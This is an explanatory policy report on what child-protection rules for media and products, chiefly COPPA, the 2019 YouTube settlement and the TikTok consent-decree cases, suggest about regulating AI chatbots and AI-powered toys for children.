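# What earlier child-protection rules for media and products predict for AI

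## What the rules require and whom they would bind in AI

Child-protection rules for media and products are laws, regulations and industry codes that limit what companies may sell to children, show them or collect from them. Governments have written such rules for medicine bottles, toys, television, video games and websites, with very uneven results. Lawmakers are now extending them to artificial intelligence, chiefly companion chatbots (chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations) and toys that run on the same technology. The older rules offer evidence of how companies respond when governments regulate what reaches children, but the evidence is patchier than the fame of some of the rules suggests.

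### Kinds of rule

Most of the rules belong to one of nine kinds. A single statute often combines several.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | Allows a practice once a parent has agreed to it | A game website must ask a parent before it stores a ten-year-old's home address. |
| Design duty | Obliges a company to build a service so that it suits the children likely to use it | A video app must start a teenager's account on the private setting. |
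| Performance standard | Sets a result that a product must achieve in a defined test and leaves the method to the maker | A medicine cap must defeat most of a panel of small children who try to open it. |
| Pre-market testing | Bars sale or release until the product has passed a test | A crib must pass a laboratory's strength test before a shop may sell it. |
| Programming quota | Obliges a broadcaster to carry a minimum amount of one kind of program | A television station must air a few hours of educational children's programs each week. |
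| Advertising limit | Caps or bans advertising to children | An hour of cartoons may contain only so many minutes of commercials. |
| Age rating | Puts a recommended or minimum age on a product | A label on a video game's box gives 16 as the minimum age. |
| End-user tool | Supplies a safeguard that works only if someone finds it and switches it on | A parent sets a PIN that blocks films for adults. |
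| Liability after harm | Lets an injured person claim damages from the company | Parents sue a toymaker after their child chokes on a loose part. |

The kinds of requirement differ in who has to act before a child is safer. A consent rule depends on a parent reading and answering a request, and an end-user tool depends on a parent opening a settings menu. Under a performance standard for medicine caps, the parent has nothing to set up because the cap is already on the bottle. The cap is a default protection, meaning a safeguard that is on from the start.

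Regulators also let companies choose among kinds of safeguard. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), under Germany's youth media law a provider of material for viewers aged 16 and over can choose to show it only late in the evening, attach an electronic age label that filter software can read, or run a light check of the viewer's age. A provider of hardcore pornography must instead identify each customer reliably and authenticate that customer again at every visit.

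### What a company must know

A child-resistant medicine cap works on any small child who picks up the bottle, but a website serves adults and children through the same page. A legislature that wants to protect only the children therefore has to decide when a company's duties begin. It does this through a knowledge standard, which specifies what a company must know, or have reason to know, about a user's age before the duties apply.

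The Future of Privacy Forum's *Now, On the Internet, Will Everyone Know if You're a Child?* describes the two main knowledge standards in American law. A company has actual knowledge when it is aware of a user's age, perhaps because a child typed in a birthdate or mentioned being in fourth grade. It has constructive knowledge when the law presumes awareness because the company should have known, for instance if it suspected that a user was a child and chose not to ask. Many state laws add the phrase "willfully disregards", which usually counts as a form of constructive knowledge, although Florida and California treat it as actual knowledge.

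The main federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services directed to children, and those whose main audience is children must treat every user as a child. A general-audience service is covered only if it has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13, and it does not have to ask users their age.

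COPPA gives a general-audience company an incentive not to check its users' ages, because it owes those users nothing under the law if it never checks. If it does check and finds an 11-year-old, it must notify the parents and obtain their verifiable consent or stop collecting the child's data. Checking therefore creates legal exposure, and it costs money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, confirmed in its February 2026 enforcement policy statement that an age check that identifies a user as 11 gives the operator actual knowledge.

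An advertising company can deny knowing that it receives children's data even when the evidence suggests otherwise. *Informing Future Privacy Enforcement by Examining 20+ Years of COPPA* (Egelman, 2023) describes how ironSource, an advertising company, denied in its public disclosures any knowledge of receiving data from children's apps. Researchers found that it was receiving such data from developers with names like "BabyBus Kid Games" and "GameForKids". The developers would have entered those names when they signed up, and each transmission identified the app that sent it. In a separate case in 2020, a federal court in New Mexico held that an advertising network is liable only if it has direct and clear awareness that an app is for children, not if it reasonably should have known. This standard is hard to meet even where the evidence of awareness looks strong. Inside Privacy's *FTC and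 New York Attorney General Reach $170 Million Settlement* reports that YouTube had made contradictory statements about whether children used it, and that the FTC would still have had to prove in court that the company knew the status of each channel.

Egelman proposes a constructive knowledge standard for the companies that receive the data, since they could look up an app's category in a fraction of a second. Congress has moved some way in this direction, and by July 2026 the Senate and the House had each passed a bill that would change COPPA's knowledge requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 redline Senate vs. House* (2026) shows the phrase "knowledge fairly implied" beside actual knowledge. The Reason Foundation's *Congress doesn't need to abandon the "actual knowledge" standard* objects that a vaguer test would push companies to collect more data about everyone, including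 adults, to feel safe from prosecution.

The strength of the objection depends on what "should have known" covers. If it covers only information a company already holds, the company needs no new data, and ironSource would have had no excuse. Georgetown Law (2025), examining Colorado's "willfully disregard" wording, concluded that platforms have ways to tell that some of their users are minors. If courts read the test as a duty to investigate, the Reason Foundation's prediction looks sound. The 2026 bills expressly do not require companies to verify ages, but the Congressional Research Service's *Identifying Minors Online* (2026) notes that companies might start doing so anyway.

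The FTC tried a narrower fix in a February statement, promising not to prosecute general-audience or mixed-audience companies for collecting personal information without parental consent if they use it only to determine age, protect it and delete it promptly. Companies can therefore check ages without that penalty, but they still face the legal consequences of finding that a user is a child. A former FTC official told White, in *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, that this "puts companies in a bind", because a company that adopts the tools needs to have the rest of its compliance in order.

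A legislature can also base the duties on a service's likely audience rather than on what the company knows about any one user. Maryland's design law covers services that children are reasonably likely to use, and a company's audience figures, advertisements or own research can bring it under the law. Britain's design code lets services choose between treating all users as children and reliably telling children from adults. Under either law, a company gains little by avoiding knowledge of a user's age. The difficulty is then with older teenagers, since both laws protect people under 18 and a 17-year-old browses much as an adult does.

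### Finding out a user's age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The weakest is self-declaration, where the user types a birthdate or ticks a box. Lueks and colleagues sort the stronger methods by their evidence. Verification relies on an official document, or on an institution such as a bank that has already seen one. Estimation predicts age from a face, voice or movement, and inference uses the user's online behavior. A company can also leave the decision to a parent, but it must then establish that the adult is the parent.

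Each method of checking age has a weakness. Documents are accurate, but children seldom have them. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 1.7% of Americans aged 14 and 15 held a driver's license in 2024, and 25% of those aged 16. Estimation needs no document but is least accurate near the ages that matter. Lueks and colleagues cite 2024 tests by the US standards institute in which even the best facial systems missed teenagers' ages by three to five years on average, and every system placed fewer than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age. Newer systems may do better, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) concludes that no single signal of age is sufficient. In December 2025, the standards body ISO (2025) published an international standard that gives the industry a common framework for age-assurance systems.

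Each website could check users' ages itself, or an app store or a phone's operating system could check once and pass on an age range. Bills in Congress would require app stores to do it, and Apple already lets an app learn that a user is below a certain age if the parents have agreed to share that. A child can get around a check by the app store or operating system fairly easily by using a family computer or a borrowed phone.

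### Who controls an AI product

Several companies usually stand between the training of an AI model and the child who talks to it. A foundation model developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others or uses it in its own products. An app deployer offers the app, service or toy that runs on the model. An app store or toy shop then distributes the product. These terms differ from those in EU law. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act refers to model providers and system providers, and reserves "deployer" for whoever uses the system under their own authority. A company that sells a talking toy would usually be a system provider under the Act, but is an app deployer in this report.

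Suppose such a company builds its bear on another firm's model. The model's developer chose the training data and trained the model to refuse certain requests. The toy company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the child speaks, which might give the bear a name, a cheerful temper and a liking for secrets. The toy company also decides whether the bear remembers earlier conversations, what parents can see and which ages to print on the box, and the shop decides whether to stock the bear.

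The developer's choices limit the deployer's. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a hierarchy in which the developer's instructions take precedence over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's. A published example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the document into hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. Tone and style are defaults, while the hard rules include extra safeguards for users under 18. Memory, monitoring and other product features are not part of the model. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document intends.

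Knowledge is split between developers and deployers differently from control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but do not know how customers will use them. Deployers know the setting but are often smaller and less technically able. The toy company knows that its users are five years old because it chose that market. Unless the deployer passes on the child's age, the model can infer it only from the conversation, and safeguards for minors do little for a child whom the model treats as an adult. The developer is thus in a similar position to the advertising network. It could often work out from a customer's name or product what kind of people use the product, but an actual-knowledge rule would give it a reason not to try.

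Reed and colleagues, writing about banks, online platforms and data protection, would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, but would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible. The same principle applies to children's products, though the roles can overlap. OpenAI, for example, both develops and deploys ChatGPT. A deployer may also retrain part of a model and weaken its original safeguards in doing so. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) calls a company that retrains a model in this way a downstream developer. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can no longer see how others use it.

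Distributors matter more than their small part in the design suggests. Egelman reports that app developers worry much more about being removed from an app store than about attention from a regulator, which they consider unlikely.

### Judging whether a rule worked

Four questions help compare rules as different as a bottle-cap test and a television quota. The first is what led to the rule's adoption, such as a run of deaths, a scandal, or an industry's fear of something stricter. The second is how companies evaded it. Some break a rule openly, while others read its definitions narrowly or turn to displacement, which means moving the practice to a place, product or age group that the rule does not cover. The third is how it was enforced, and whether the law contained a safe harbor, a provision that treats following an approved code or program as meeting the legal duty. The fourth is what changed,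 including both what companies altered (output) and what happened to children as a result (outcome).

Australia's recent law barring under-16s from certain social media services shows how much a rule's output can differ from its outcome. Platforms reported removing or restricting 4.7 million accounts in the first months, according to the Australian regulator's figures, as cited by the Congressional Research Service. The regulator also surveyed 898 parents and caregivers in January and February 2026, six to eight weeks after the law took effect. Among parents whose child had an account beforehand, about seven in ten said the child still had one. The survey was early and relied on what parents knew. Even accurate account counts would not show whether the children who lost their accounts were better off.

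To show that a rule caused an outcome, a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without it, ideally from a comparison group that the rule did not reach. Few child-protection rules have been tested this way. COPPA's safe harbor is a partial exception. Researchers compared children's apps certified by an approved program with apps that were not, and Egelman reports that the certified apps were no more likely to comply. But the comparison measured the apps' behavior, which is an output rather than an outcome, and companies had chosen whether to seek certification.

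The effects of product safety rules are also hard to measure because injury rates were often falling before the rules took effect. If deaths from a hazard were already declining by 5% a year, they would be about 23% lower after five years even if a new rule did nothing. A fair test compares the later figures with that trend, but the trend is easy to misjudge when the yearly numbers are small.

The well-known cases are also not a random sample. People remember the rules that succeeded dramatically or failed embarrassingly, and write less about the ones that companies quietly obeyed. American courts have blocked several state laws on children's internet use before they took effect, so those laws never produced any evidence of whether they work. The success rate among famous cases is therefore not a reliable estimate of how likely the next rule is to work.

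Past cases are better evidence of how companies respond to rules than of how much safer children became. Court files, company statements and product changes can establish that a firm relabeled its audience or dropped a feature, and why, without a comparison group. If companies in several industries responded the same way under similar incentives, it is reasonable to expect AI companies to do the same under those incentives. This inference is weaker where the products differ in ways that affect the rule. A bottle cap does not change after it passes its test, but a deployer can rewrite a chatbot's persona overnight, and a developer can replace the model behind a toy that a child already owns.

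## COPPA: parental consent for data about children under 13

COPPA has been in force since April 2000, and many companies have adapted to its consent rule by making sure they never need a parent's consent.

### How the law came about

By the late 1990s companies were using websites to question children directly. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) gives several examples. KidsCom, a pen-pal site, released children's contact details to other users without telling parents. A Batman site told children to be good citizens of Gotham and fill out a census, and another site asked children whether their parents owned mutual funds.

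In March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites, 212 of which appeared to be for children or teenagers under 16. It found that 89% of those 212 sites collected personal information from children, 54% disclosed something about their practices, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control. The FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said that the industry's voluntary efforts "have not met with great success" and that companies needed more incentives.

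Congress passed COPPA four months after the FTC published these figures. Industry and consumer groups both supported it, according to the FTC's *Implementing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act* (2007). The lead sponsor, Senator Richard Bryan, warned that predators could use what the sites published and that marketers could befriend children without their parents' knowledge. But his evidence was a survey of business practices, not a count of injured children, so there was no baseline of harm for measuring the law's effect later.

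The age line came from the FTC's recommendations. For children 12 and under, the FTC wanted companies to get a parent's consent first. For older children, Government Technology reported, it recommended only that companies notify parents and let them have the information removed. Congress enacted only the rule for the younger group, so COPPA's protection ends completely when a child turns 13.

### What a company has to do

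Suppose a company runs a drawing website for eight-year-olds and wants to show each picture with the artist's full name and town. It has to take the following steps.

1. The company works out whether the law covers it. A drawing site for eight-year-olds is plainly directed to children. In less obvious cases the FTC looks at marketing, statements to parents and complaints. When it sued the maker of Sendit, a messaging app, in 2025, it cited advertising that called Sendit a "Gen Alpha social networking app", as Brandenburg and Vandris (2026), in *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal About COPPA Risks*, explain. It also alleged actual knowledge, since more than 116,000 users had apparently given an age under 13.
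2. The company posts a notice of what it collects and why, and sends a notice directly to the parent.
3. It obtains verifiable parental consent, which means using a method that, given the technology available, should ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. The FTC expects a more reliable method if the company will disclose the information to others. Because the drawing site will publish names, it needs something like a payment card check, a signed form or a phone call.
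4. The parent may later see the information, have it deleted and forbid any more collection. The company must keep the information secure, and it may not demand more than the activity needs. It could not, for example, make children supply a phone number in order to enter a drawing contest.
5. The company may join one of the safe harbor programs that the FTC has approved. In most circumstances the program's own reviews and discipline then take the place of an FTC investigation.
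6. If the company breaks the rule, the FTC can seek a civil penalty for each violation, up to $53,088 in 2025. State attorneys general can also sue, but parents cannot.

The FTC settles COPPA cases for a tiny fraction of the maximum penalty, which could in theory exceed $50 billion for a service with a million unlawful child accounts.

### Terms of service that exclude children

A company with a general audience may find it easier to bar children under 13 than to ask their parents for consent. It can set a minimum age of 13 in its terms of service, ask for a birthdate at sign-up and turn away anyone who enters a younger age. A ten-year-old who enters an earlier birth year gets in, and the company still has no actual knowledge of the child's age.

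This is usually lawful, but it can leave the child worse off than an honest answer would. A ten-year-old who joins by claiming to be 13 will be listed as 18 in the company's records at age 15, and will lose any safeguards for teenagers three years early.

Parents often help their children get around age limits. In 2011 danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14 for their paper *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account. Of those parents, 82% knew about the account when the child signed up and 76% helped create it. Across the whole sample, 36% said their child had joined before turning 13, and about two-thirds of that group had helped. Only 53% of all the parents thought Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third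 of those thought it was a recommendation.

These parents had made the decision Congress wanted parents to make. But Facebook received a false birthdate instead of their consent, so it never sent them a notice or treated the account as a child's. The survey covered one platform, relied on what parents reported, and did not examine whether early membership harmed anyone. It is still good evidence that an age limit in the terms of service does not keep children out when their parents see no reason for the limit.

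In its 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission warned that general-audience websites were attracting younger children and suggested age verification technology as a supplement to the law. TikTok's American business still asks every user for a date of birth. It says it also has systems that find children under 13 who gave a false one (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*).

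### Children's apps and third-party code

Companies whose products are obviously for children cannot avoid COPPA this way. Enforcing the law against them became harder when children moved from websites to phones, because an app can send data about a child without the child entering any information.

The FTC's COPPA rule, as amended in 2013, covers location data, photographs, recordings and persistent identifiers. A persistent identifier is a number, such as a phone's serial number, that lets a company recognize the same user over time and across apps. Companies may use these identifiers without parental consent for "internal operations", which include contextual advertising (ads chosen to match the app rather than the user). They may not use them without consent to build a profile of a child. Egelman objects that the exemption is vague and that none of the permitted purposes technically requires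 the data.

The amended rule also holds an app's developer responsible for what third-party code in the app does. Developers usually include ready-made components from other companies, known as software development kits (SDKs), to show advertisements, count users or report crashes. These components send data to the companies that made them.

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps from Google's program for family apps, whose developers had all affirmed that they complied with COPPA. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone with a modified version of Android that recorded which data the app read and where it sent them. A program tapped and swiped at random in place of a user.

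Because the program tapped at random, an app that sent a user's location during the test could not have obtained verifiable consent from a parent first. Every transmission the program caught was real, but the method undercounts them, because the program missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found in a comparison on 401 apps.

About 57% of the apps potentially violated COPPA. Reyes and colleagues also found 237 apps certified by one of the seven safe harbor programs.

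| What the app did | All 5,855 apps | 237 certified apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sent identifiers to a company whose own terms ban its code from children's apps | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| Sent personal data at least once without standard encryption | 40.0% | 32.5% |

Much of the 57% must rest on weaker charges such as missing encryption, because at most about 24% of the apps fall in the first two rows. Reyes and colleagues call only the first row clear violations, and note that some transmissions might fall under an exemption that an outsider cannot see. Still, the first row covers 4.8% of the sample, or about 280 apps, all from developers who had promised to comply.

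Certification did not help much. The certified apps did better on encryption but worse on the two more serious counts. Results varied by program. Of the 24 apps certified by TRUSTe, 10 sent location or contact details, compared with 1 of the 66 certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit. These groups are small, and most programs did not publish lists of their members, so the researchers had to find the apps through web searches. Egelman argues that the incentives are wrong because protection from the FTC is most useful to companies with something to hide, and those with good practices have little reason to join.

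Third-party code explains much of the rest. Facebook's component had a setting that let developers mark an app as being for children. Of the 1,280 apps that used the component, 75 consistently turned the setting on, 342 set it to "false" and 836 never sent it. Some apps contained advertising software that chose among buyers while the app was running, so the developer could not have listed in advance who would receive the data. Of the apps that sent personal data, 87% did so at least once before the user had touched the screen.

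Egelman attributes most of this to misunderstanding. He describes a later survey in which 80% of developers said they were familiar with COPPA, but many misread their own duties or believed that someone else was checking apps for them. A small studio could understandably believe this after Google had admitted its app to a program for families. Google did ask developers to certify that they complied, but Reyes and colleagues saw little or no sign that it checked. Google itself owned Crashlytics, one of the components whose terms prohibited use in children's apps.

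Money, as well as misunderstanding, helps explain the mistakes. Advertising based on a user's behavior earns more than contextual advertising, so developers who left the settings alone usually made more money than those who corrected them. Egelman would move the main burden to the app stores and the companies that receive the data, which are far fewer than the developers and can check thousands of apps automatically. But COPPA exempts the stores if they only offer access to other companies' apps.

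### Enforcement and the TikTok cases

The FTC had brought 12 COPPA cases by February 2007, and Egelman puts the average over two decades at about two a year. If 57% of the apps in the 2018 study broke the rule, that sample alone included more than 3,300 violators. With so few cases, developers had little reason to fear enforcement, at least until the penalties grew.

| Year | Company | Payment |
|---|---|---|
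| 2015 | Two small app studios | $360,000 |
| 2016 | InMobi, an advertising network | $1 million |
| 2019 | Musical.ly, now TikTok | $5.7 million |
| 2019 | YouTube | $170 million |
| 2022 | Epic Games, maker of *Fortnite* | $275 million |
| 2025 | Disney | $10 million |
| 2026 | TikTok and its parent ByteDance | $400 million, a quarter of it conditional |

The YouTube and Disney cases were about who had to label videos as made for children. TikTok's case is the best test of whether a penalty changes a company's behavior, because the government twice accused the company of violating COPPA.

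Musical.ly was a video app that ByteDance bought and merged into TikTok. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Musical.ly knew young children were using the app and collected their names, email addresses and other information without asking their parents. Children's profile photos and videos were public, and adults could find and message users within 50 miles. Musical.ly paid $5.7 million and accepted a consent decree, which is a court order that both sides agree to and a judge can enforce. The decree required the company to take down every video made by a user under 13, and to destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent for it, according to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026). The decree's reporting and record-keeping requirements run until 2029.

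In 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance. It alleged that TikTok had knowingly let children create accounts and interact with adults since 2019, the same year the company promised a court that it would obey the law after earlier violations. Claims Journal (2026) describes millions of accounts for children under 13 without their parents' knowledge or consent, and obstacles for parents who wanted the data deleted.

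TikTok and ByteDance settled in August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the terms described in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court ended the 2019 decree. The department argued that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed substantially since 2024. A mostly American-owned joint venture had taken over the American service earlier in 2026.

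On September 18, Judge George Wu indicated that he would keep the decree, writing that without further details he could not tell whether the changes were a "durable remedy". At a September 21 hearing, he said he would not end it just because the government asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole $400 million settlement, while Law360 mentions only the request to end the decree.

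The sums are small relative to the company's revenue. Press reports put ByteDance's 2019 revenue at about $17 billion, so the first penalty cost it roughly three hours of revenue. TikTok's reported American revenue was about $16 billion in 2023, so $400 million equals nine days of it. That is less than one day of ByteDance's worldwide revenue in 2024, reportedly about $155 billion. It would be fairer to compare the penalty with TikTok's earnings from users under 13, and it would look heavier beside that much smaller sum. But the alleged violations went on for years, and the company kept the growth that came with them.

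TikTok agreed to pay the $100 million, about 17 times the original penalty, only if the court stopped supervising the company. Constantin points out that this can be read as a price the government extracted or as what release was worth to TikTok. Either way, TikTok cared about an order with three years left to run. This suggests that continuing supervision bothers a large company more than a single payment does, though the first five years of the order apparently did not stop the conduct alleged in 2024.

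### The 2025 amendments and AI training

The FTC amended the rule again in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates. Companies need a written policy on how long they keep children's data and may not keep it indefinitely. Safe harbor programs must publish lists of their members, so researchers no longer have to search for certified apps.

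The most important change for AI is that a company must now get a parent's separate consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In explaining the final rule, the FTC said that disclosure to train or otherwise develop AI is not integral. Parents can therefore let a child use an app and still refuse to let its operator pass on the child's data for training.

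When a homework app runs on another company's model, the app deployer has to send the child's question to the foundation model developer to get an answer, and that disclosure is probably integral to the service. If the developer also wants to keep the conversation and train its next model on it, the deployer needs the second consent. A company that trains its own model on conversations from its own app does not need the second consent, because it discloses nothing to a third party. It still needs the ordinary consent and must follow the limits on retention.

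Those limits followed a 2023 FTC allegation that Amazon had chosen to keep the voice recordings of tens of thousands of children forever. Commenting on the FTC's draft of the new rule later that year, Bedoya called a ban on indefinite retention critical because machine learning needs ever more training data. The 2025 amendments left the knowledge standard unchanged for both chatbots and websites because it is set by the statute, which only Congress can change.

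### Whether the law failed

Critics can argue that COPPA failed, citing the children on Facebook, the apps that broke the rule and the second TikTok case. Its defenders reply that it set norms for services openly aimed at children.

The best evidence for the defense comes from the FTC's 2007 review, in which operators of major children's websites said they had redesigned their activities to collect little or no personal information. They relied on exceptions that let a site take a child's email address to answer a single question, or to send a newsletter if the parent had a chance to opt out. The FTC's staff looked at the most popular children's sites and found the same pattern. Children's sites had not disappeared, although one commenter thought the rule might have helped close some small ones during the internet crash of 2000.

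This evidence is limited because the FTC was reviewing its own rule and the companies had reason to describe themselves as compliant. But it fits what Reyes and colleagues found 11 years later. Only 107 of the 5,855 apps they tested sent out an email address and 10 sent a phone number, whereas 89% of children's sites had collected personal information in 1998. The two studies are not strictly comparable, partly because the program that tested the apps tapped at random and could not fill in forms. Together, though, they are consistent with companies having stopped openly asking children who they were while hidden tracking through identifiers spread.

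Some people also doubt that the law was aimed at a serious harm. Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in 2020 that many violations of privacy laws, including COPPA, do not involve much harm as lawyers usually understand it. Bedoya answers with FTC cases. On Musical.ly, adults reportedly messaged and sexually harassed children. The FTC alleged that *Fortnite*'s default settings let adults talk to children by live voice, and that Epic Games put the switch to turn this off on a hard-to-find settings page.

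These harms are serious, but Bedoya's examples also support the critics. The main danger to the children came from the design of the services, which put them in contact with strangers. COPPA applied only because the companies had also collected data without consent. If Epic Games had properly asked parents for consent, COPPA alone would not have required it to turn off voice chat.

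## The 2019 YouTube settlement and the labeling of children's videos

The FTC's 2019 COPPA case against YouTube and its parent, Google, changed how more than 170,000 channels earn money from children's videos, because YouTube places the ads on all of them. Most COPPA cases changed the conduct of only one company.

### What Google told toy companies

A person had to be at least 13 to hold a Google account, but anyone could watch YouTube without one. YouTube recognized returning devices by their persistent identifiers and used the data it collected to choose advertisements. When a four-year-old watched nursery rhymes on a parent's tablet, YouTube tracked that viewing without asking the parent.

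In April 2018 more than 20 advocacy groups filed a complaint with the FTC accusing Google of profiting from the data of tens of millions of American children (Consumer Federation of America, 2018). A Google spokesman replied that "YouTube is not for children" and pointed to YouTube Kids, a separate app with selected videos, according to TheBlaze's *Child consumer groups file complaint with FTC against YouTube for targeting children* (2018).

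In slides that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) attached to its complaint, Google told the toy company Mattel that YouTube was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11 against top TV channels". It told Hasbro, another toy company, that YouTube was the favorite website of children aged 2 to 12 and the main place where children discovered new toys. Yet the FTC alleged that Google told one advertising firm that it had no users under 13, so its channels did not need to comply with COPPA.

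The contradiction mattered because YouTube's liability depended on what it knew. YouTube did not make the videos, and since 2013 the FTC had said that a platform is generally not responsible for children's content made by others unless it actually knows it is collecting personal information from that content's audience. The law firm ZwillGen describes the YouTube case as the first in which the FTC enforced this principle. The FTC had to show what YouTube knew about its channels, but not that YouTube knew the age of any particular viewer.

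The slides alone would probably not have been enough, since they described YouTube's audience as a whole. Other evidence concerned particular channels and videos. Some owners had told YouTube that their channels were for children. YouTube had rated millions of videos as intended for ages 0 to 7, and its staff had picked children's videos by hand for YouTube Kids while the main site showed targeted advertisements with the same videos. Together with the slides, this evidence made it hard for Google to argue that it hadn't noticed its young audience. Collins, in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy*, concluded that what a company tells its board, its advertisers and the public can all become evidence of what it knows.

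### The order and the label

Google and YouTube agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York State, without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) called the illegal collection "extremely lucrative" and noted that the FTC was sanctioning Google over privacy for the third time since 2011. *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019), by the FTC's chairman and another commissioner, replied that the penalty exceeded what Google had earned from the channels it actually knew were for children.

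The order the FTC obtained also required YouTube to build a system in which channel owners state whether their videos are directed to children. YouTube launched the system in January 2020.

1. The owner labels a whole channel as "made for kids" or "not made for kids", or decides video by video.
2. On a video made for kids, YouTube turns off personalized advertising and chooses advertisements by the video's subject instead. It also turns off comments, notifications and saving to a playlist, and autoplay leads only to other videos made for kids.
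3. These limits apply to every viewer in every country, adults included. YouTube therefore does not need to find out who is watching or ask a parent for consent.
4. YouTube's software looks for unlabeled children's videos, using signs such as child actors, toys and songs, and can overrule the owner.
5. The FTC can seek a penalty from an owner who labels a video wrongly. In 2019 it put the maximum at $42,530 per video.

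YouTube went further than it had to. The order did not require the software in step 4. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in their economic study, *COPPAcalypse?*, that COPPA's exemption for internal operations covers personalizing content. Some of the features YouTube removed may therefore have been lawful, and the effects of removing them come partly from YouTube's choices.

### Why one order reached so many businesses

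The FTC brings few COPPA cases, but the YouTube order affected thousands of businesses on a single day, including foreign channels that the FTC could hardly have sued. It reached them all because YouTube sells the advertising and runs the features, so once a video is labeled as made for children, its owner cannot keep personalized advertisements on it.

YouTube required uploaders to state whether their videos were made for children, whereas Facebook let app developers skip a similar setting. A foundation model developer could likewise require every app deployer to state whether its product is for children, then turn on safeguards based on the answer.

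The order applied only to YouTube. Simons and Wilson noted that Facebook, Snapchat and other platforms did not have to build such a system, and that COPPA does not require a platform to find out whether other people's content is for children. The FTC could require YouTube to build the system only as part of settling alleged violations.

### What happened to children's channels

Creators feared a large loss of income. When some channels turned off personalized advertising as an experiment, their advertising revenue fell by 60% to 90%. One creator of children's videos gave Johnson and colleagues data showing a 73% fall in advertising prices after the change. YouTube does not publish its prices, so nobody outside the company knows how typical these cases were.

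There is better evidence on what the channels produced. Johnson and colleagues studied 5,066 top American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Before the settlement, 697 published only videos made for kids, 597 published some, and 3,772 published none.

To estimate the settlement's effect, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose general-audience channels went from 10 videos a month to 11, while children's channels went from 10 to 9. Without the settlement, the children's channels would presumably have reached 11 too. The researchers would therefore attribute a loss of two videos out of 11, or 18%, to the settlement.

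Those monthly numbers are invented, but 18% is also the real result. The final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, published in the journal *Management Science*, gives these estimates for children's channels:

| Measure | How the researchers measured it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Number of new videos | −18% |
| Original content | Share of videos that did not mostly repeat the channel's earlier ones | −9% |
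| Manual captioning | Share of videos with captions that did not come from YouTube's automatic system | −28% |
| Viewer ratings | Likes per view | −9% |
| Views | Views of the channel's videos | −20% |

Production and viewing also became more concentrated among the top children's channels. A likely reason is that small channels depend more on personalized recommendations to find viewers. But YouTube removed personalized advertising and the other features at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

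The method works only if output on children's and general-audience channels would have followed the same trend without the settlement. Advertisers might have shifted their money to general-audience channels, which would exaggerate the gap. Johnson and colleagues checked for this in their 2024 draft by comparing children's channels' output with their own output a year earlier, and found almost the same fall. The sample probably understates the losses, because it came from a list of top channels compiled in 2021, after the hardest-hit channels could have dropped off.

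A harder problem is that the researchers relied on YouTube's labels to identify children's videos. If a children's channel labeled all its videos as general-audience and the software missed this, the study would have counted the channel in the comparison group.

According to the draft, 36% of the mixed channels published only general-audience videos in 2020, compared with about 2% of the channels that had been entirely for children. Some of the mixed channels may have changed little except the label, or started aiming at 13-year-olds instead of 12-year-olds. Such displacement would mean that the fall in children's content on mixed channels is overstated. Most channels that made only children's videos could not switch in this way. About 17% of them released nothing in 2020, compared with 5% of general-audience channels.

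### Whether children were better off

The study measured the drawbacks of the settlement but did not try to put a value on the benefit the FTC wanted, which was less tracking of children. Johnson and colleagues thought children's privacy in general was probably worth a great deal, but were unsure how much children gained when YouTube stopped using identifiers tied to a device.

The researchers also did not observe any children, so a 20% fall in views does not show whether children were better off. The children might have gone outside instead or moved to a worse app.

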